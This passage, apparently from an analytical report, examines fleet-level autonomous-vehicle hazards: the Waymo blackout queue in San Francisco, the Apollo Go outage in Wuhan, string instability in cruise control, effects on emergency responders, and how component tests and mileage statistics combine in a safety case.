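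Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, helping the second car first achieves nothing, so agents would have to free the cars in the right order. That may be difficult if the company's system treats each car separately. The accounts of a quarter of the city's 42 incidents mentioned more than one automated car. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the local firefighters' union said he had seen robotaxis travel in a long line, and that if the first got stuck, the rest did too.

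### A queue with 70 agents

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests its cars send, so the following rates are assumptions. If 70 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can clear 140 requests a minute.

If 100 requests arrive each minute, at random moments, fewer than one in a hundred has to wait at all. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After five minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 300/140 minutes, or a little over two minutes. In general, with arrival rate λ, capacity μ and time *t* since the surge began,

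wait = (λ − μ)*t* / μ.

Doubling the demand has made a negligible wait long enough to count as a stoppage under the regulator's definition, although no agent has slowed down and no car has malfunctioned. The delay also outlasts the surge, because agents clear the backlog at only 40 a minute if demand drops back to 100 a minute. The backlog from five minutes of excess demand therefore takes another seven and a half minutes to clear.

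Cars that block one another can make the queue sustain itself. Suppose that ordinary demand is 120 a minute, and that each request that has to wait causes 0.2 further requests on average, because other cars get stuck behind the waiting one. While there is no queue, 120 a minute is comfortably within capacity. Once a surge has created a queue, every request waits, and the total becomes

120 / (1 − 0.2) = 150 a minute.

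The backlog then keeps growing by 10 a minute even after the original cause is gone. Smith's spiralling delays could have arisen this way, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The example probably overstates Waymo's capacity that evening. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place between the first outages and the suspension of service, they would have averaged only about 25 a minute, and many involved no request. A waiting car presumably doesn't send a second request, so at most 829 cars in the affected area could have been in the queue at once. At the assumed 30 seconds per request, and with no requests from other cities, seventy agents would clear 829 requests in six minutes. Either the surge was highly concentrated and came on top of a heavy ordinary load, or agents needed much longer than 30 seconds per request. The longest blockages probably had other causes too, such as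 cars that someone had to retrieve.

### Caution for one car, overload for many

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. This was sensible for a single car. A signal may look dark because it has lost power or because sunlight is hiding the lamp, and crossing on a hidden red light could kill someone, so a few seconds' wait for confirmation is worthwhile.

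How long a car waits for remote help depends on how many other cars need help at the same time. On an ordinary day, a few signals fail in different places, and a small group of agents can serve thousands of cars because few request help at once. A blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help at once for the same reason. If the cars are programmed to be more cautious, each sends more requests, and the others wait longer in intersections. Waymo said it was refining the checks that trigger these requests "to match our current scale".

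In assume-guarantee terms, each car assumed that an answer would arrive promptly. The agents could guarantee this only while demand from the whole fleet stayed below their capacity. Testing one car with one agent could not have established that it would. But an engineer could have found the problem on paper by multiplying the number of cars by the requests each would send in a blackout and comparing the total with what the agents could handle. The blackout is therefore evidence against treating a fleet as many copies of a tested car, but not against using contracts that include a limit on demand.

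### The Apollo Go outage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Riders could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some cars stopped on elevated roads and that riders were stuck for up to two hours.

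Police said nobody was injured, but Internet Info Agency (2026) reports rear-end collisions behind cars that had stopped in the main lanes of the Third Ring Expressway. This claim needs confirmation because the police statements quoted in these reports don't mention collisions, though a car that stops in a fast lane is clearly at risk of being hit from behind.

Apollo Go's support also failed its riders. One rider, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), saw a message promising staff within five minutes, waited ten, and then reached an employee by pressing the emergency button. The employee blamed a network fault. Another rider's emergency calls kept getting cut off, and reaching customer service took more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A company representative told City News Service that they knew nothing of a widespread malfunction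 and could look into it only with a vehicle number, according to *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Internet Info Agency adds that the app still showed interrupted trips as running normally. In STPA terms, the representative's process model covered single cars, and the representative had no feedback about the fleet.

In a preliminary finding, police attributed the outage to a "system failure". Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a cloud communication fault or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop" in each car. On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. FintecDaily reported that, as of early September, Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the outage or what it had fixed. A cloud fault is plausible because so many cars stopped on one evening, but a faulty software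 update or map could also have stopped them together.

Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that several Chinese agencies, including the industry ministry, responded to Baidu's outage by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles and telling local governments to strengthen safety reviews. Robotaxi companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan.

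*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations were back in force by late July. Apollo Go had suspended its service throughout Wuhan after the outage and returned to three of the city's districts about four months later, in early August. FintecDaily describes a limited restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the busiest parts of the city, with long waits for a car in one district. Chinese authorities have also proposed a road safety law that would define the responsibilities of automated vehicles and their manufacturers. The OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) links the proposal to the outage.

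By mid-2026, Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres without anyone at the wheel. That is substantial evidence about how the cars drive, but most of it came from cars that depended on the same company's systems, so it could not rule out a shared failure like the one on 31 March.

### Overload and shared fault

In San Francisco, the power cut came from outside the company and the confirmation checks worked as Waymo intended, but the agents' shared capacity ran out. In Wuhan, the police finding suggests that something in Apollo Go's own systems failed and affected many cars at once.

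The difference affects how each failure could be prevented. Extra agents could have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would have done little for the cars in Wuhan if those cars had lost contact with the company. A backup server might have helped in Wuhan, but in San Francisco it would only have delivered more requests to the same busy agents.

The two cases may be more alike than they look, however. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost their connection, each may also have followed a cautious rule that makes sense for one car, which is to stop when it can't reach anyone for help. But a hundred cars stopping at once can close main roads and leave riders unable to reach support staff. TechNode's analysts similarly say that the safe stop may not have been designed for large-scale failures. Nobody has published the cause, so this is a guess.

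### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to reduce the number of requests that cars send to agents. Waymo can now do this by marking a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context. However, agents then no longer check the cars' decisions at some dark signals. How much that matters depends on how often agents used to correct the cars, which Waymo has not published. The mark on the shared map is also another common dependency, because a mistake in it affects every car in the region.

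Waymo can also add agents. If each request takes 30 seconds, 200 requests a minute would fully occupy 100 agents, so a company with 70 would need at least 30 more, who would have little to do on most days. Waymo executives told the March hearing that the company can add agents to match demand and had improved its staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that they could not say how many people it had added. People outside the company would need that number to repeat the queue calculation for the next blackout.

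With better triage, the company would need fewer extra agents. Agents could first help cars that are blocking an ambulance or a line of other robotaxis, and leave cars parked safely at the kerb until later. The company would need to know which car is blocking which, and would probably need to connect its queue to the city's emergency dispatch. In March, Waymo would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. During the blackout, the city had sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. At 5:43 p.m., dispatchers were phoning Waymo about a car that was fully blocking the street.

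Stopping the service earlier would also have reduced the load. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react faster than in December, when they took 55 minutes. But suspending rides doesn't clear the streets, as the reports between 6 and 8 p.m. show, and it leaves people without transport during an emergency. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith accepts restrictions during major events as a short-term measure in some situations, but objects to them as a permanent answer because a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital.

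San Francisco wants the state to require robotaxi companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, test the plans in joint exercises, and give cities data on where and for how long cars stall. This addresses shared risk because a plan that works for 100 cars may fail for 800. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the loss of some commercial secrecy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further in April 2026 and gave itself the power to limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A smaller fleet sends fewer requests and blocks fewer streets. But Waymo reports that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do in San Francisco. If that is roughly right, replacing Waymo's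 trips with human-driven ones could injure more people than the stalls do.

A company could also divide its fleet into groups that use separate servers and receive software updates on different days, so that one fault stops only some of the cars. The company would then need extra equipment and would have to validate and support several software versions at the same time. Dividing the fleet would not have helped much in San Francisco, where all the cars faced the same dark traffic signals and relied on the same agents.

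California's newest rules focus on getting cars out of the way. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, emergency officials can close an area electronically, and a company then has two minutes to order its cars to leave. State law also requires a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. These measures should help when a single car is at a fire, but in a traffic jam, a car that receives the order on time may still be unable to leave.

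The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed", and asked that companies prove their systems can handle large-scale incidents.

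## Traffic hazards that no single vehicle causes

The robotaxis that stalled together in San Francisco and Wuhan shared agents, servers or software. Cars that share only the road can also create a hazard together, because each car reacts to the one ahead and the people nearby react to both. A car that drives acceptably by itself may therefore contribute to a traffic jam, a collision between two other cars or an ambulance delay.

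### How a small slowdown grows

When a car slows briefly, the car behind it has to slow too. The disturbance dies out if every driver slows slightly less than the driver ahead, but grows until some cars stop if every driver slows slightly more. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they travel backwards along it.

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give the mathematical condition. Suppose a line of cars is moving at a constant speed and something disturbs it slightly. Each following car then accelerates or brakes according to

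acceleration = *a* × (change in gap) + *b* × (change in its own speed) + *c* × (change in the leader's speed).

If *a* > 0 and *b* < 0, the car is locally stable, which means that it returns to its proper distance behind a leader driving at a constant speed. String stability also requires

*b*² − *c*² ≥ 2*a*.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which uses the accelerator and brakes to keep a set distance from the car ahead, provides a real example. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, fitted a model of this kind to measurements from several cars. At its shortest following distance, one of them accelerates by 0.052 metres per second squared for each extra metre of gap, and by 0.338 for each metre per second by which the leader is faster. It aims to stay 0.82 seconds behind. This gives

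*a* = 0.052, *c* = 0.338, *b* = −(0.338 + 0.052 × 0.82) ≈ −0.381.

The car is locally stable, but *b*² − *c*² is about 0.031, less than 2*a* (0.104), so a line of these cars is not string stable. If the leader's speed oscillates at the worst possible frequency, the swings in speed grow by about 13 per cent with each car. The simple condition ignores the fitted model's sensing delay of 0.95 seconds, which raises the growth to about 28 per cent.

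With the same responses and no delay, the car would have to follow 2.5 seconds behind to meet the condition, and a lane could then carry only about half as many cars. Stronger responses to the leader's speed would also help, but might make the ride less comfortable.

### Cruise control on the road

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two makes, driving more than 1,200 miles with ACC on. By their analysis, every model was string unstable at both its shortest and its longest following distance.

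They then checked the result for one car model with eight vehicles in a single lane. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed with ACC at the shortest setting. Each braked harder than the one ahead. By the last car, the 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. That car dropped below the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and left the driver in control. (Korbmacher and colleagues give the final dip as 19 mph, but that is the increase over the leader's dip.) The mathematical model fitted to two-car tests had predicted a smaller dip for this slowdown.

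Other tests generally agree. Korbmacher and colleagues review an experiment in which seven cars with ACC and lane centring travelled almost 500 km on public roads. Groups of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked colliding. In another test, with cars from four manufacturers, the ACC took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react. However, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a moderate-length line of cars can damp some disturbances even if its ACC is string unstable.

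There is strong evidence that these ACC systems amplify disturbances, but weaker evidence that they are worse than human drivers. In a well-known 2008 experiment, 22 drivers on a circular track started with equal spacing and soon produced a jam with no obstacle to cause it. But Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, found that 25 human drivers in a line in Hefei, China, damped small disturbances. The researchers attribute this to drivers leaving disproportionately large gaps at higher speeds, which absorb a slowdown before it reaches the next car. When they simulated the same situation with ACC, six separate waves of slow traffic formed. They compared real drivers with simulated ACC cars because no large data set exists for a long line of ACC cars in ordinary traffic.

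None of these tests involved a robotaxi. ACC is a driver assistance feature, and a robotaxi's planner can use much more information than the gap and speed of one car.

String instability is an emergent hazard, since every car can follow its leader safely and the line can still produce a jam. A compositional argument can still rule it out, because if no car amplifies a disturbance at any frequency, a line of such cars won't either, at least in one lane and for disturbances small enough for the linear model to apply. Engineers can check this requirement with two cars. A manufacturer that tests only whether its car keeps a safe distance will miss the hazard because its specification doesn't require the car to avoid amplifying disturbances. Researchers have already proposed adding this requirement.

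### A few cars that calm the rest

Because traffic is this sensitive to how each car follows the one ahead, one car can also remove a wave. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. They told the drivers to follow closely and catch up whenever a gap widened, so that nobody would deliberately smooth the traffic. After waves had formed, one car began to hold a steady speed near the average, slowing only when it got too close to the car ahead. The table compares traffic during the waves with the best period under each method.

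| How the one car was controlled | Variation in speed | Excessive braking events per vehicle-kilometre | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, at a speed chosen by observers | −81% | 8.58 to 0.12 | +14% |
| By a trained human driver | −50% | 9.50 to 2.27 | +10% |
| Automatically, using its own estimate of the average speed | −55% | 9.66 to 2.47 | −2.5% |

The human driver's success suggests that driving style matters more than automation. The best result also depended on a narrow range of speeds. The wave almost disappeared at 7.5 metres per second, but it returned when the researchers raised the target to 8, which was faster than the surrounding traffic.

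A circular track exaggerates the benefit because the controlled car affects every other car and nobody can overtake it. The CIRCLES project, a group of universities and car makers, tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its fleet of 100 cars. A central planner sent each car a target speed, and a controller in the car determined how closely the car could follow it. Some of the planner's traffic data was about three minutes old, so the planner had to estimate current conditions. Controlled cars made up about 2 per cent of nearby traffic, according to the project summary *CIRCLES*.

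*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed one of these cars as it drove in one lane of the four-lane road during the morning rush hour. Speed variance was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in the traffic ahead of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and waves began to reappear after about 600 metres.

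That is impressive for one car in open traffic, but it may look larger than it is next to the track result, because halving the variance reduces the standard deviation, the measure in the table, by about 29 per cent. The traffic ahead is also an imperfect comparison, since waves can fade for other reasons.

Less hard braking should mean fewer rear-end collisions, but this is an inference, because these experiments measured braking and speed and were far too short to measure crashes.

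### More automated cars in the mix

Researchers have mostly used simulation to study how traffic changes as the share of automated cars rises. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) compared shares of 30, 70 and 100 per cent. Traffic waves dissipated at 30 per cent, and at higher shares some cars no longer had to stop completely. In earlier simulations reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues, cruise control in only 20 per cent of cars almost eliminated congestion.

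Researchers chose the rules that the simulated cars followed, and many of those rules were string stable. The commercial systems that Gunter and colleagues tested were not string stable, so increasing their share of traffic could make traffic waves worse. A forecast based on the share of automated cars is of little use unless it also specifies how those cars follow others.

*Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) illustrates this with a real car driving in simulated traffic. One controller reduced fuel use in the traffic behind by an average of 4.5 per cent compared with a model of a human driver. Another saved energy for its own car by leaving a larger gap, but increased fuel use behind it by 0.9 per cent. A company that measured only its own car would have counted both as improvements.

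These studies cover traffic flow and energy use. They do not show how the number of crashes changes with the share of automated cars. A line of cars smoothly following one another is also a poor model of a city street with cyclists and delivery vans.

### Robotaxis and the drivers around them

On city streets, other people's reactions matter more than waves. A robotaxi that brakes hard for a harmless object may avoid it but may surprise the driver behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes to a stop at 7 metres per second squared and the driver then brakes equally hard, the second car hits it at about 35 km/h. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, the driver can stop in time.

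The driver behind would often be legally at fault for leaving too small a gap. An STPA analyst would still count the robotaxi's hard braking as an unsafe control action, because drivers do follow that closely.

This calculation shows how cautious braking can cause a crash, but not how often it does. The useful comparison is how many times per mile robotaxis and human-driven cars are hit from behind on the same streets. The share of a fleet's crashes in which another car hits a robotaxi from behind is misleading, because it rises when developers eliminate most of the crashes their cars cause, even if other drivers hit robotaxis no more often than before.

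Caution can also cause delays at junctions. A car turning left across oncoming traffic has to wait for a long enough gap. If *q* cars arrive per second at random and the driver needs a gap of *T* seconds, the average wait is

(*e*^(*qT*) − 1) / *q* − *T*.

With 900 oncoming cars an hour, a driver who accepts a 5-second gap waits about 5 seconds on average. A robotaxi that waited for an 8-second gap would wait about 18. This would delay everyone behind it, and some drivers may respond by overtaking or by accepting a dangerously short gap themselves. The gap sizes are assumptions, and the drivers' reactions are conjecture. The evidence of long waits includes isolated cases such as Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, about a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at a junction and finally called the police. A breakdown or a lost connection could explain that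 case better than caution.

Pick-up points create a different problem because a company may send many cars to the same place. If a kerb has room for four cars and each stops for two minutes, it can handle at most 120 pick-ups an hour. If demand exceeds that after a concert, the extra cars would have to circle or stop in a traffic lane, even though each was sent to a reasonable place to meet its rider. The Fourth of July jam in San Francisco shows that crowds can trap many robotaxis, but flat batteries also contributed to it. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports that one car caught fire after driving over a lit firework. Clustering at pick-up points is therefore a plausible mechanism, but it has not been measured well. A company can probably prevent it more easily than independent taxi drivers could, since one dispatcher can spread the pick-ups over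 several streets.

People may also learn to take advantage of a car that always gives way. A pedestrian gains by stepping into the road if

benefit > probability that the car does not stop × cost of being hit.

A pedestrian stepping out in front of a human driver has to allow for the chance that the driver is distracted or aggressive. If people come to believe that a robotaxi always stops, the perceived risk of stepping out is close to zero, and even saving a few seconds is enough reason to do it. Drivers can reason the same way about cutting in front of a robotaxi.

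This would mainly slow the robotaxis down, as long as their detectors work. But a pedestrian who has learned the habit might try it in front of a car that fails to detect them, or one driven by a person. A safety record from a fleet's first years would also come from a period when people had not yet adapted to it. This argument is conjecture. Testing it would require observing the same crossings over several years to see whether people begin to leave smaller gaps in front of robotaxis than in front of other cars.

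### Fire engines, ambulances and police

Obstruction of emergency services is better documented. Fire engines and ambulances depend on other drivers to make room, sometimes by mounting a kerb or crossing a red light when an officer waves them through. A robotaxi that stops in its lane may be following a sensible rule for uncertain situations, but on a narrow street it can block the road.

In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that the cars' makers solve the problem (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas had already responded to such incidents with rules requiring licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

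A robotaxi can also cause trouble by continuing to drive. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo car tried to get around police cars performing a traffic break. Officers use a traffic break to slow all the traffic behind them, for instance so that debris can be cleared from the road. It works only if drivers understand that they must not pass. The road ahead may look clear, so a system that checks only for obstacles could pass the police cars.

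Some of the burden arises because human taxi drivers do more than drive. For example, they can wake a passenger who has fallen asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a rider in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. Nobody was hurt, but the crew could not take another call during that time.

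Some of the delays in these incidents were measured, including the 40 minutes that a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. But human drivers block ambulances too, and the reports do not include a comparison of how often human-driven and automated cars do so per mile. Cities could make that comparison if dispatchers recorded every obstruction by either kind of car.

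### What crash rates leave out

Developers can answer all these concerns by citing their injury records. Waymo, for example, reports an 88 per cent reduction in serious crashes in San Francisco. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) describes the company's record as improving, with caveats. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that reports the company's injury data alongside disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

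A count of all crashes involving a robotaxi, regardless of fault, includes those in which another driver hits it from behind. If cautious braking caused many serious injuries this way, it would raise Waymo's serious-injury rate. The low rate is therefore good evidence that such crashes do not cancel the benefit of better driving.

The count does not include a collision between two other cars after one swerves around a stopped robotaxi, or a patient whose ambulance arrives late. In both cases the robotaxi may be undamaged, and the company may never learn what happened.

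Suppose a city has 1,000 serious-injury crashes a year and robotaxis drive 1 per cent of the miles. At the human rate, they would be in about 10 of those crashes. With 88 per cent fewer, they are in about one, which prevents nearly nine crashes a year. If their presence increased crashes among all the other vehicles by only 0.9 per cent, it would cancel that reduction.

Such a small increase would be very hard to detect, since an annual count of 1,000 typically varies by about 30 through chance alone. But it is also unlikely, because each robotaxi would have to cause almost as many serious crashes among other road users as an average human-driven car is involved in. Robotaxis could also prevent crashes indirectly, for instance by keeping to the speed limit and so slowing the drivers behind them.

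If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is roughly right, its injury record indicates that replacing human-driven trips with Waymo's probably reduces serious crashes overall. The record does not show whether the fleet delays emergency services, because it does not measure ambulance journey times. It is also weak evidence about a city where robotaxis drive half the miles, because their effects on one another and on other people's habits could be much larger there.

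### STPA for a road

An analyst can draw a control structure for traffic as well as for a car. In a line of cars using ACC, each controller receives feedback about the car ahead but not about the cars behind. Nobody controls the wave, and the driver who starts it may never find out. The planner on Interstate 24 filled this gap by collecting data from the whole road and sending commands to some of the cars.

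In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems*, Ejaz and Chikonde (2022) applied STPA to an automated car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. The control structure also includes conventional cars and their drivers. Ejaz and Chikonde identified unsafe control actions, brainstormed possible causes, and drew a network showing how the causes and actions affect one another.

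They then calculated each item's betweenness, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. The road authority's inadequate planning of maintenance scored highest, and Ejaz and Chikonde conclude that this factor is vital to the safety of automated cars. The wider boundary was useful because an analysis limited to the vehicle would probably have missed this factor. But betweenness describes the diagram, and analysts who drew different links would get a different ranking. A cause can also connect to many others and still rarely lead to a crash. Ejaz and Chikonde recommend adding probabilities to the links between causes and unsafe actions. This would require data on near misses and on crashes among other road users, as well as on the automated car's own collisions.

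## Combining component and whole-system evidence in a safety case

Safety depends on how a car's parts interact with one another, with people and with the rest of the traffic. A developer could take this point too far and argue as follows:

1. Whether the car is safe depends on interactions.
2. Tests of single components leave most of those interactions out.
3. So component tests are no evidence of safety, and only the record of complete cars on real roads counts.

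The first two steps are sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because evidence that is insufficient on its own can still be useful. A car whose brakes fail on a test rig is unsafe almost regardless of its other parts. A component test can therefore show that a car is unsafe, even though passing the test is not enough to show that the car is safe. The conclusion also makes the whole safety case depend on the driving record, which accumulates too slowly to establish how often the worst outcomes happen.

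### How many miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*rn*), which is 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it matches a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is slightly out of date. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives newer national and state figures, and a November NHTSA press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives the rate for early 2026.

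| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 273 million |
| United States, January to June 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Arizona, 2025 | 1.50 | 200 million |
| Georgia, 2025 | 1.02 | 294 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that the 2025 rate requires. But the company does not publish a separate result for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for statistical significance. The rule of three also applies only to a record with no deaths. After one death, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the fleet needs 431 million miles to show that it matches the 2025 rate.

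A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. Showing that a fleet's death rate is a fifth of the human rate would take nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death.

These distances are only a rough guide. The national rate includes rural roads and motorways, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo advises against using a national average, because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

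Safety can be assessed over far fewer miles for more common outcomes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a system matches it. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in about three of these crashes, while human drivers would have been in 58 over the same distance. This is strong evidence about the whole system, but it is weaker for individual cities. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, where its cars drove 67 million miles, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.04 per million miles, well below the local benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, where they drove 8.6 million miles, the upper bound is 0.35, above the local benchmark of 0.22, so the cars there could still be worse than human drivers.

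### A fleet that changes during the count

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays the same throughout the count. Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and 271.3 million by June 2026, so they drove nearly two-thirds of the total in a single year. The total was 220.6 million in March 2026. Mileage then grew by 14 per cent in Phoenix and by 60 per cent in Atlanta, so the mix of streets was changing too.

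At that quarter's pace, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 273 million new miles. The faulty release behind its school bus recall was widely in use for only about two months. A developer who relied on the absence of deaths to prove each release safe would have to freeze the software for more than a year, which would delay fixes as well as the introduction of new faults.

Waymo pools the miles driven on all its software releases, explaining that dividing them would reduce statistical power and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. This is reasonable for estimating the fleet's overall effect, but a pooled average provides little evidence about the latest release.

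An average can also hide differences between cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers overall, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though on a small sample.

Miles driven by a fleet of 300 cars are weak evidence about the safety of a fleet of 3,000 that shares the same remote agents, because the larger fleet can overload the agents.

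### What component tests do better

Component tests can find rare faults before anyone is exposed to them. Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that Waymo was most clearly at fault in one where a wheel came off. A fleet may drive tens of millions of miles before a badly attached wheel causes a crash, but a mechanic can check the wheel in minutes.

These tests also help to locate causes. If a fleet starts hitting more cyclists, engineers cannot tell from the crash rate whether the detector, the planner or the brakes changed. Replaying the same recordings through the old and new detectors might show within a day whether the detector did.

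Finally, component tests make it practical to change parts of the system. A developer who fits new brake pads can repeat the brake tests and check that the results still meet the planner's assumptions. If only whole-system evidence counted, the developer would have to restart a 273-million-mile count after fitting the pads, and defenders of the compositional position are right that nobody could develop a car this way.

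### Five steps for one constraint

Component tests are most useful when engineers derive them from the hazards of the whole system. The example below uses the constraint that the car must not pass a loading school bus, which Waymo's cars violated repeatedly in Austin and Atlanta. The design and numbers in the example are made up.

Engineers start with the hazard of the car moving past a bus while children may be crossing the road. To prevent this, the car must stop before it reaches the bus and wait until loading has finished. Engineers must then make this constraint testable. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of Waymo's criteria for approving a release, under which engineers identify and interpret the applicable road rules, then translate them into testable requirements. They must also rank the constraint against others.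 Here, waiting for a loading bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

The second step is to allocate the constraint to components and write down the assumptions each one depends on. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 41 metres to stop. It covers another 8 metres during a half-second processing delay and should stop 6 metres short of the bus, so it has to detect the signals from at least 55 metres away.

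| Component | Its share of the constraint | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Report the bus and its signals from at least 55 metres away | The lenses are clean and no other vehicle hides the bus |
| Tracker | Keep the bus marked as loading until perception reports the lights off and the stop arms folded | Perception has reported the signals at least once |
| Planner | Stop 6 metres short and wait, even if another function requests movement | The mark arrives within half a second |
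| Brakes | Slow the car at 3 metres per second squared, then hold it still | The road is not icy |
| Remote agent | Report the bus as clear only after seeing the lights off and the arms folded | The video is live and sharp |
| Operations staff | Restrict driving near schools if violations exceed a limit | Somebody reports the violations |

The allocation can already expose a problem. A detector with the 76.8-metre range of Autoware's default would pick up the bus only 1.4 seconds before the car reached the 55-metre mark, which leaves little time to recognize lamps that are dark for part of each flash. The engineers could use a camera with a longer range, or make the car slow down for every school bus until it has read the signals.

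Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, similarly give separate constraints to the controllers that choose an automated motorway system's trip, manoeuvre and exact movement. They expect that limiting each controller's task will reduce the number of loss scenarios and offer a way to avoid billions of miles of testing. This is plausible, but they leave the full safety analysis to a later paper.

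In the third step, engineers test each component against its own row. They can replay 3,000 separate encounters with buses through the perception software. If it misses none, the rule of three puts its miss rate below one in 1,000 for encounters like these. A hundred frames of one bus count as a single encounter, because whatever hides the lamps in one frame probably hides them in the next. Engineers need to count encounters with glare and with partly hidden buses separately.

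The remote agents can take a similar test, using clips with known answers. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 clips take 25 hours. If questions about loading buses came up 100 times a week on the road, agents would need 30 weeks to answer as many. Agents may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the company should mix the clips into ordinary shifts.

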